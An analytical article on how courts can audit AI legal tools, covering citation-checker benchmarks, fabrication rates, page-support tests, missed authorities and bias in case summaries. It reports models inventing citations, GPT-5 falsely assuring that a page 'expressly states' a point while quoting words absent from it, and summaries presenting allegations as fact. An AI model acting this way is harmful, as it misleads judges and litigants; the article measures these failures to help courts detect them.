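The study's planted fake citations are easier to catch than the fakes that reach courts. Its example is "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which a list of real abbreviations would expose without a search because the California Reporter has no fourth series. *Johnson v. Johnson*, 285 Ga. 408, the fake from *Shahid*, names a real series and a plausible volume, so a checker has to distinguish it from genuine cases that a free database lacks. High recall on the planted fakes is weak evidence that a checker can do this.

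The team tested five models as agents, which choose their own searches and continue until they reach a verdict. Each could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. For comparison, it also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, running the Opus 4.8 model with similar tools. On the 390 items that the team had held back for testing, the results were:

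| Checker | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Only about one in four of Claude Code's flags was wrong, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5's recall was much lower, at 58.2%, without search tools to access the sources. Search raised Gemini's recall by 23 points but lowered its precision by 8.

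The overall figures hide large differences between types of error.

| Error | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

In the paper's figures, five of the six checkers did worst on wrong page references, although its conclusion describes misstated content as the hardest type of error to detect "across all systems". For the sixth, Qwen3.6-27B, the two types are within two points of each other. Limited access to page numbers probably explains much of the weakness on page references, since 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5's recall on page references is also reported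 inconsistently, as 18.2% in the team's blog post and 52.8% in the paper. With either figure, a court shouldn't rely on an agent that has only free sources to check page references.

Missing sources also caused false alarms. The test items included 132 valid citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided, which is the right response when the evidence is insufficient. But the benchmark scores only flags, so it treats an undecided citation the same as one the agent has cleared. A court that adopts such a checker should have it list the undecided citations.

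Claude Code did best partly because it searched for the cited opinion's content when a search for its number returned nothing. That can locate a real case, but it doesn't verify the number, which readers of the order will use to look up the case.

Testing on short excerpts also makes these agents look better than they would on full briefs. The median excerpt had two citations, yet GPT-5 hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Running out of steps caused 36.7% of the missed errors that the team examined. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations. A court would do better to have ordinary software split a document into single citations, each with its own step limit, than to give an agent the whole draft.

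### How often current models invent citations

Liu and colleagues also measured how often AI drafts contain fabricated citations. They took real filings that cited fake cases, wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave these prompts to eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the team checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the reference.

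Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check. According to the paper, these trends "will not self-correct as models improve".

That conclusion was reasonable for free models in 2025, but it looks too pessimistic now. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.1, and Demir was already testing some of OpenAI's GPT-6 models in October 2026. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Even from memory, the best models almost never invented a section. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Smaller models that rarely used the tool did much worse.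 Qwen3-8B, for example, invented 19.2% of its citations.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a law that didn't exist, and the weakest models produced a disproportionate share of those. Another 45.2% pointed to a real law that didn't support the claim. Checking that the law exists won't catch these errors.

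Both tests concern statutes and similar rules, and a country has far fewer of those than an American lawyer has cases to cite, so the results don't establish how often models invent American case law. They suggest that inventing sources is becoming a fault of cheaper models and of models working without search. An audit therefore has to test the exact product that staff use, with search on or off as they would have it.

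The wording of requests also matters. In Naboulsi's experiments on open models, asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in models trained to follow instructions, an effect 47.8 points larger than in the untuned versions. Those models were fairly small, but the finding is a good reason to run the audit with real prompts from staff.

Court records also point to improvement. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. The database covers only fakes that courts have noticed, and recent cases may still be missing, so the fall is weaker evidence of improvement than the tests are.

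### What false alarms cost

As fabricated citations become rarer, people have to review more false flags for each one a checker finds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and a checker has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. It flags 18 of the 20 fabricated citations and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so 18 of its 116 flags are correct, a precision of 16%.

The 10% figure is realistic for a crude checker. A program that searched CourtListener and labeled every case it couldn't find there as fake would have flagged 10.2% of the citations in the Princeton briefs.

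Assuming a clerk needs ten minutes to resolve each flag, 116 flags take more than 19 hours, with over 16 of those hours spent on sound citations. Obscure unpublished cases may well take longer. A dozen false alarms in a row may also make the clerk less careful with the next flag, which could be one of the 18 correct flags.

The same checker looks excellent on a test where half the citations are bad.

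| Fabricated per 1,000 citations | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Clerk's time per fabrication found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 11 minutes |
| 250 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 13 minutes |
| 100 | 180 | 90 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 116 | 18 | 16% | 64 minutes |
| 10 | 108 | 9 | 8% | 120 minutes |

The rows differ only in the share of bad citations, with recall and the false positive rate held constant. Test designers often balance their data because a test with few errors would need to be very large to measure recall. Liu and colleagues state that the 50% rate in their excerpts doesn't reflect the real rate.

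The real rate of invented citations can be very low. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and gave a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented ones in 2025, or 0.13% of the whole set. The set includes earlier years, so the rate for 2025 alone must be higher, but even if only a tenth of the references were from 2025, it would be about 1.3%. This figure comes from scientific papers rather than legal filings, so it is only a rough guide to what a court might see.

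A tool's precision can be much lower on a court's documents than on a benchmark if errors are rarer there, and the court can estimate the drop. In the Princeton data, about 25% of citations have an error. If each flag is treated as one citation, and the test items had the same share of errors as the whole set, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. If only 2% of citations had errors, GPT-5's precision would fall from 41% to about 4%, and Claude Code's from 76% to about 17%. These estimates are rough because the benchmark scores passages of text and one citation can receive several flags.

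Lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. In the example with 20 fabricated citations, perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65% and reduce the number of flags from 116 to 28. The simplest way to lower the false positive rate this far is to have software search a second database before any "not found" result reaches a clerk.

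The more harm a missed error would do, the more false alarms are worth accepting. Demir scores checking methods by adding needless reviews and wrong citations, with each wrong citation counting k times as much, but knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research. On the rough conversion above, GPT-5 would find about four more errors than Claude Code in 1,000 citations and raise about 330 more false alarms. GPT-5 would be the better choice only if missing an error were at least 76 times as bad as a needless check. At ten minutes a check, the additional false alarms would take up nearly 13 hours of a clerk's time for each extra error found.

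## Checking that a real source supports the statement

A citation can match a real case in every detail and still mislead, because the case may not support the sentence that cites it. Looking up the citation won't reveal this, so someone has to read the source and compare it with the statement. An audit can measure how often a tool's citations fail that comparison and how much of the reading a second model can do.

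### Errors that survive a lookup

An auditor should look for four kinds of error:

- A real case that does not contain the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a court filing. The reference to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* was accurate, but the words that the filing quoted are not in the opinion. A text search exposes a false quotation, but it would have missed a false paraphrase.
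- A wrong page. The case supports the statement somewhere, but a reader who turns to the cited page finds a different subject.
- A dissent cited as the holding. A published decision includes the views of judges who lost the vote. In *United States v. Seckinger*, the rule that courts read a contract against the party that drafted it is on pages 884–885 of one reporter. Pages 890–891 belong to a dissent about the same contract.
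- An overruled case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the research tool Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as good law. The Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022.

Stanford HAI calls an answer "misgrounded" if it describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. A judge who knows the area may find nothing wrong with such an answer, so a reviewer who thinks the law sounds right still needs to open the source.

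### A scale for human raters

A yes-or-no score is too crude, because many sources support only part of a statement. Four scores are enough:

- Supports: the cited page backs the whole statement.
- Partly supports: the page backs some of the statement, or a weaker version of it.
- Does not support: the page is silent on the point, even if it covers the same topic.
- Contradicts: the page is inconsistent with the statement.

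Verma gives the example "Due process requires notice reasonably calculated to apprise interested parties", which cites *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950). On page 314, the Supreme Court said that a fundamental requirement of due process is "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case, and that the notice must leave them a reasonable time to appear. The statement follows the page closely, so it scores "supports", but other statements with the same citation would score differently.

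| Statement citing page 314 | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due process requires notice reasonably calculated to inform interested parties | Supports | The page sets out this rule |
| Due process requires such notice at least 30 days before a hearing | Partly supports | The page requires a reasonable time but sets no number of days |
| Due process entitles interested parties to a lawyer at public expense | Does not support | The page is about due process but not about lawyers |
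| A court may issue a final judgment without trying to notify interested parties | Contradicts | The page requires notice |

If the cited page does not support the statement, the rater should check the rest of the opinion and record whether any other part does. A wrong page number is easy to correct, but the court may have to remove a statement from its order if nothing in the opinion supports it.

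The rater should also record whether the passage comes from the majority opinion and whether the case is still good law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A passage can match a statement word for word but come from a court whose decisions don't bind the court writing the order.

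Some citations are not meant to support the statement directly. Lawyers write "but see" before a source that disagrees with the statement, so "contradicts" is the correct relation there. About 30% of the case citations in Verma's two collections gave background, contrast or the history of a case. The auditor should score citations like these separately or leave them out.

Two raters should score each citation independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should see the source but not the tool's explanation of it, because models sometimes invent the supporting text.

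The audit should then report two failure rates. If 170 of 200 citations are rated "supports", 18 "partly supports", 9 "does not support" and 3 "contradicts", the failure rate is 6% when partial support counts as a pass and 15% when it doesn't. A court may accept partial support in a research memo that a clerk will rework, but not in an order that is ready to sign.

### Verma's experiment

Apurv Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, tested whether AI models can tell supported citations from unsupported ones. Verma took real citations from federal court opinions and from briefs to the Supreme Court, kept those offered as direct support for a legal statement, and altered them at three levels of difficulty:

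- Easy: replace the citation with one from an unrelated document.
- Medium: replace it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs lacked the text needed for this level.
- Hard: keep the case and change only the page.

Verma had first tried asking a model to write the errors, but it often altered text that belonged to other citations.

Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, or the full case if the citation gave no page. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Missing sources therefore can't explain the models' mistakes on page references, although they could partly explain those in the Princeton benchmark.

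Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy changes. On opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the medium changes but only 37% to 61% of the page changes. On briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the page changes. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower statements, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but did not test this. The table shows results for six of the 14 configurations.

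| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
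| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o caught the most page changes in opinions, but it also flagged about one in three sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only one in 24 of them but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages.

Suppose a court checks 1,000 citations with page references, 50 of them to the wrong page, and the false positive rates for opinions apply. Opus 4.6 would catch 18 errors and raise 39 false alarms. GPT-4o would catch 30 errors and raise 332 false alarms, about 24 more false alarms than Opus 4.6 for each additional error caught. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would also catch 30 but raise only 124 false alarms, so a court would have no reason to choose GPT-4o.

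Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a court should expect its own results to differ. But more capable models didn't always do better in the experiment. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in the test, caught fewer wrong pages than either of the company's Sonnet models.

### How the models went wrong

The models often accepted a page because it came from the right case and dealt with a related subject. One opinion quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quoted words are on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a quotation that does not appear on page 371.

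In about two-thirds of the page changes that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included an assurance that the page supported the point, for example that the page "expressly states" it. A clerk who reads only the explanation has no reason to doubt it.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt. It told the model to check that any quoted words were on the page, to judge that page instead of the case's general topic, and not to describe the page as expressly stating something unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These were the results on opinions:

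| Model | Wrong pages caught, standard prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False positive rate, standard prompt | False positive rate, stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |

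With the stricter prompt, every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, rather than better at telling wrong ones from right ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled, but it is too harsh an assessment of Opus 4.6. In the example of 1,000 citations, the stricter prompt would help Opus 4.6 catch seven or eight more errors and lead it to raise nine or ten more false alarms, a trade-off most courts would probably accept.

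Ordinary software can do part of this job better. Most of the altered page references followed a direct quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these altered references, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A program that searches only the cited page for the quotation, instead of the whole decision, would flag most of these errors without a model. People and models could then concentrate on checking paraphrases.

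Verma also tried a subtler swap, replacing the cited case with one that the original case had criticised or distinguished (explained why it did not apply). With the standard prompt, the models caught 68% to 100% of these errors, which doesn't support the paper's suggestion that they may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. Each set had fewer than 40 items, so this is weak evidence either way.

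### Whether the altered pages were really wrong

Changing the page number in a citation doesn't always create an error. Judges often repeat a rule in the introduction, the analysis and the conclusion, so the new page may support the statement as well as the old one did. A model that correctly accepts such a page would be marked wrong.

To check the labels, Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers. On average they agreed with 88% of the labels for opinions and 84% for briefs, though individual agreement on the briefs was as low as 70%. All three judged the same ten citations in each collection and agreed unanimously on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs.

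This check provides only limited evidence. The samples mixed sound and altered citations, so the 88% and 84% do not apply to page changes alone. The analysts also saw the full cited document, whereas the models saw only the page. The appendix lists seven of the ten shared citations from briefs as medium changes, although the briefs had no medium level.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 12% of the altered pages in opinions still supported their statements and were therefore mislabeled as errors. A perfect checker would then score 88%, and GPT-4o's score of 60.6% would mean that it detected at most 69% of the real errors. The faulty labels would explain less than half of GPT-4o's shortfall from 100%.

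The evidence of a serious weakness is much stronger for opinions than for briefs. If 16% of the altered pages in the briefs still supported the statement, a perfect checker would score 84%, and the best models scored 82.7%. Faulty labels could therefore in principle explain nearly all of those models' misses. However, quoted words were often missing from the altered pages, which suggests that many misses were real. The brief collection also had at most 145 citations with page references, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

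A court that builds a test this way should have someone read every altered page and remove those that still support the statement.

### Checking against the whole opinion

Models do much better when they have the full decision and only have to judge whether any part of it supports a statement. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this in *When Citations Mislead?* with 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court. The decisions supported a quarter of the descriptions, contradicted half and did not address the rest. The best of seven models classified 97% correctly.

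Overall, the seven models marked as supported 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. Noticing that something is missing from a long opinion is harder than spotting a conflict. This is a good reason to score "does not support" and "contradicts" separately, since a checker may handle one much better than the other.

Among the contradictions, the models were least accurate on descriptions that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or a dissent's view to the majority. They classified 86% of these correctly, compared with 97% of descriptions that changed a condition in the court's rule.

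Some of the apparent errors are debatable. One description called a case an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identified the statute that makes this conduct a crime only by its number, so the expected answer was that the decision did not address the point. Most of the models accepted the description, and many lawyers would too. Demir and Canbaz used models to write the descriptions, and they report no systematic check of the labels by lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, had also extracted the real examples used to write the descriptions, and this may have given it an advantage.

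Even so, given the contrast with Verma's results, a court could have a model first check whether a case supports a statement at all, and have people check the page. Using models from different developers may also help, because all seven models failed on only eight of the 3,396 descriptions. If two models disagree, a person can read the opinion.

### What tests of commercial research tools have found

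The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with retrieval come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the team put more than 200 questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

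The 17% to 33% range is the share of answers counted as hallucinated, not the share of citations that failed. An answer counted as hallucinated if any part of it was false, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. If each answer makes five statements, and each statement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of answers will contain at least one error. The team also deliberately chose difficult questions, including some with false premises and some about recent changes in the law.

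Later tests have measured different things. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms wrote 200 research questions with reference answers and expected sources. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had produced them. Four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT and the specialised products both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the specialised products averaged six points higher on the quality of their sources.

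Those results are encouraging, but the four products did not include Lexis or Westlaw, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker results out, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. The score for sources combined their relevance, validity and strength, so it doesn't show how many citations failed to support a statement.

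Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the Lexis and Westlaw features that survey the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw AI 58%, when answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. A 50-state survey is harder than most questions in a court's daily work, and the team had to cut much of the context to fit Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query. The team included developers of a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%.

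Court records show that errors still reach filings. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Demir mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases don't show how often errors occur. Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford measurement on the current versions, so a court that subscribes to one of these tools has to score a sample of the tool's citations itself.

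### Authorities that the tool left out

The checks so far all start from something in the draft, so they cannot reveal a controlling case that the tool left out. Williams calls that an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission such as a misquotation or a false holding.

Williams cites a New York judge who identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. One form is ignoring controlling decisions of the state's own appeals courts. Auditors can test for this with questions on which the state's rule differs from that of most other states.

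In the survey by Afane and colleagues, about 69% of the laws that Lexis+ AI reported were on the answer key, but the tool found only 29% of the laws on that key. Someone who checked only the reported laws would have judged the tool moderately accurate and had no sign that it had missed most of the laws on the key.

Before anyone runs the tool, two people should therefore research the question separately, without AI, and list the decisions and statutes that a competent memo would have to discuss. For a closed case, they can start with both sides' briefs and the court's ruling, but they should also search for authorities that everyone missed. The list should concentrate on controlling authorities, because Vals AI found that some questions have an almost limitless number of possible sources.

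The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how complete they are:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

If one researcher finds 12 authorities, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they have found 14, so about one is probably missing. The formula assumes the two searches are independent. But both researchers will find the best-known cases first, so the real number missing is likely to be higher.

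Even an answer key prepared by experts can have large gaps. Afane and colleagues used a list that federal attorneys had spent more than six months compiling. STARA appeared to have reported 181 laws wrongly, but a manual review found that 135 of these were correct and the attorneys had missed them. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team didn't make the same full correction for Lexis and Westlaw, so their scores are probably somewhat too low.

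When a tool cites a source that isn't on the list, a person should read the source before scoring it as irrelevant. If it belongs on the list, the auditor should add it and rescore every tool and human researcher against the new list.

The results should include the share of controlling authorities found and the share of memos missing at least one. If 30 memos each need three controlling authorities and the tool finds 81 of the 90, it has found 90% of them. But if the nine omissions are in nine different memos, 30% of the memos lack an authority that could change the outcome.

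## Checking that summaries keep disputed points disputed

Before trial, nobody has decided whose account is true, but a summary can turn "the plaintiff alleges the defendant was speeding" into "the defendant was speeding," which presents the allegation as fact. A search for invented facts won't catch this, because the words are in the plaintiff's complaint and the summary has only left out who wrote them.

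A missing "alleges" matters more at some stages of a case than at others. An American judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the omission changes little. On a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to rule without a trial, the judge must decide whether the parties genuinely dispute a fact that matters. Presenting the speeding as fact in effect decides that question. A summary that was harmless on the motion to dismiss can therefore mislead the judge if staff reuse it for summary judgment.

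A summary can also present disputed law as settled, for example by giving one side's version of a rule as "the rule" when appeals courts have split on it. The Merlin draft in the Texas election case did something similar when it adopted the plaintiffs' constitutional standard.

In *When AI Writes the Law*, MacKenzie (2026) uses the term "evidentiary laundering" for a related problem, in which a model rephrases technical evidence and omits its error rates and limitations. MacKenzie, a retired judge, gives no figures for how often this happens.

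### Listing what the parties contest

The answer key for this test is a list of statements from the file. For each one, the auditor records the status, who asserts it and where it appears. A road accident case might include these:

| Status | Example | Who asserts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged | The defendant was driving at 50 mph | Plaintiff, in the complaint |
| Denied | The defendant was not driving above 30 mph | Defendant, in the answer to the complaint |
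| Testified to | The car was doing "about 45, but it was dark" | A passenger, under oath |
| Unsettled in law | Breaking the speed limit is negligence in itself | Some courts, while others disagree |
| Admitted | The defendant owned the car | Both sides |
| Found | The plaintiff sued in time | The court, in an earlier order |
| Settled in law | Drivers owe other road users a duty of care | Courts that bind this one |

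The first four are disputed and the last three are not. For unsettled law, the auditor has to check which courts' rulings bind the court that will use the summary. Two other appeals courts may disagree about a rule that the court's own appeals court settled years ago.

Disputed points in the pleadings are fairly easy to list, because in American civil cases the defendant's answer has to respond to each allegation. Finding them in testimony takes longer, because no document marks where one witness contradicts another and someone has to read both transcripts.

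The status of a point can also change during a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a paper on AI and Polish public procurement appeals, describes a system that stores each allegation as current, withdrawn or accepted by the other side. It keeps withdrawn allegations on record so that the reasons for the decision can mention them without analysing them. A court's list should likewise give each point's status as of the date of the file, or a tool may lose marks for correctly reporting that a party has dropped a claim.

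A model can draft the list, but a person should check it against the file. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes an attempt to use Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the facts that criminal courts had established. A generic description of what counted as a factual statement didn't work reliably, so the team had to write a prompt specifically for the task. It can be just as hard to establish whose statement it is. Walker (2017), writing about software that analyses legal decisions, treats identifying the source of each proposition as a separate step that the analyst has to complete before extracting any argument.

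### Scoring the summary

The auditor then looks for each disputed statement in the summary and gives it one of five scores. For the allegation about 50 mph and the passenger's testimony, the scores could look like this:

| Score | What the summary might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | "The plaintiff alleges that the defendant was driving at 50 mph" |
| Turned into fact | "The defendant was driving at 50 mph" |
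| Given to the wrong party | "The defendant states that she was driving at 50 mph" |
| Weakened | "The passenger testified that the car was doing 45" |
| Left out | Nothing about the allegation |

"Weakened" means that the summary names the right speaker but blurs the dispute or drops a qualification, in this case "about" and "it was dark". The choice of verb can also blur the dispute. "The plaintiff pointed out that the defendant was speeding" names the plaintiff but implies that the plaintiff is right.

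Attributing a statement to the wrong party can be worse than presenting it as fact. In the table, this error makes the plaintiff's accusation look like the defendant's confession. Older models could also confuse the roles of people in court, which might make a lawyer's argument look like a ruling. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (2024) reproduces a summary of an Indian judgment that refers to a judge called M. L. Mehta. The judgment mentions no such judge, only an advocate named K. L. Mehta.

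Suppose the file has 40 disputed statements and the summary produces these scores:

| Score | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | 31 |
| Turned into fact | 5 |
| Given to the wrong party | 2 |
| Weakened | 0 |
| Left out | 2 |

The summary keeps 31 of the 40 disputed statements, or 77.5%. It mentions 38 of them and presents 5 of those 38 as fact, or 13%. The court needs both figures, because a tool can lower the second by mentioning fewer statements. A summary that mentions only 10 of the 40 and presents one as fact lowers the second figure to 10%, but it keeps at most 9 of the 40, or 22.5%.

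The auditor should also score some statements that a party has admitted or the court has found to be true. Otherwise a tool could get full marks by writing "allegedly" before everything, including undisputed facts such as the defendant's ownership of the car. Marking an undisputed fact as disputed also wastes time, since the judge may look for a dispute that doesn't exist.

Next, the auditor should check which side the errors help. If 4 of the 5 statements turned into fact are the plaintiff's, and each side made about half of the disputed statements, the summary tilts towards the plaintiff. With 20 statements each, the tool turned 20% of the plaintiff's statements and 5% of the defendant's into fact. If the plaintiff had made 32 of the 40, the rate would be 12.5% for both sides.

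One summary whose errors mostly favor one side is weak evidence that the tool is biased. If each error were equally likely to help either side, at least 4 out of 5 would help the same side 37.5% of the time. At least 16 out of 20, the same proportion, would do so only 1.2% of the time, so that result would be much harder to attribute to chance. These figures assume independent errors, so the 20 should come from many files. The auditor also has to classify the sides the same way in every file, for example as plaintiff and defendant, or by which side filed more pages.

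### The party-swap test

A gap between the sides can have several causes. The plaintiff's filings may come first or be longer, the model may treat a bank differently from a tenant, or the plaintiff may write in a way that is easier to mistake for fact. To tell these apart, the auditor can change one thing about the file, run the tool again and compare the scores statement by statement.

The easiest thing to change is the order of the filings. Suppose the tool presented four of the plaintiff's claims and one of the defendant's as fact when the plaintiff's brief came first. If the numbers reverse when the defendant's brief comes first, the tool probably favours whichever side it reads first. If they stay the same, order isn't the cause, and the auditor can swap the parties' names throughout the file while leaving the arguments unchanged. If the errors then move to the other side along with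 the bank's name, that suggests the model is reacting to the name.

Swapping the labels "plaintiff" and "defendant" is riskier, because the plaintiff usually has to prove the claim and the swapped file may no longer make legal sense. In a criminal case, the prosecution and the defence have such different duties that testers can realistically change only the order or the names.

Nobody appears to have published a party-swap test of court summaries. The nearest precedent, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), tested decisions by having models judge legal disputes and then reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. Three models, including a version of Gemini 3 Pro, tended to favour the first party, and five, including Claude Haiku with and without extended reasoning, tended to favour the second. Reversing the order also changed many individual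 results in ways that a consistent preference for one position doesn't explain. The auditor should therefore compare individual statements as well as totals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Some of those changes will be random, because a model can produce a different summary each time. The auditor should therefore have the model summarize the unaltered file several times first. If those summaries present between three and five of the plaintiff's statements as fact, a fall from four to three after the swap is no evidence that the swap had an effect.

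Real files are rarely balanced, so it may help to include a few artificial ones that are. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes using OpenAI's o1 to condense 500 appeals into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers told o1 to change the names, make both arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won. If a tool consistently treats the two sides differently in files like these, the quality of the arguments is a less likely explanation. A person would still need to check that o1 had followed the instructions, and the result would apply only to short, tidy files.

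### Witnesses' limitations in parliamentary inquiries

The experiment closest to this test comes from parliament. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, introduced RI-Bench, which tests how models use material that others have prepared for them. One part uses 120 inquiries by select committees of the UK Parliament, which collect written evidence from witnesses and publish a report. (Another part concerns false statements by lawyers in court.)

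The team chose two witnesses on opposite sides of each inquiry and rewrote one important factual claim from each witness so that it carried two limitations, such as a small sample, a single region or provisional data. Eight models, each acting as committee chair, then read the evidence and wrote a report with numbered conclusions. An automated scorer checked whether each report cited each claim and, if so, kept at least one of its two limitations.

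The models ran once with only the role and the task, and once with a list of seven duties. One duty was to distinguish "contested evidence and uncertainty from established findings".

| Model | Cited claims that lost both limitations | The same, with the list of duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 33% |
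| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 42% |
| All eight | 47% | 33% |

The duties helped most of the models, but not the best one or Qwen. Some of the overall improvement could have come from the models citing different claims, so Xie and colleagues looked at the 723 claims that the models cited both times. The share of these claims that lost their limitations fell from 46% to 33%. The models restored limitations to 139 of the claims but dropped them from 51 that had kept them before.

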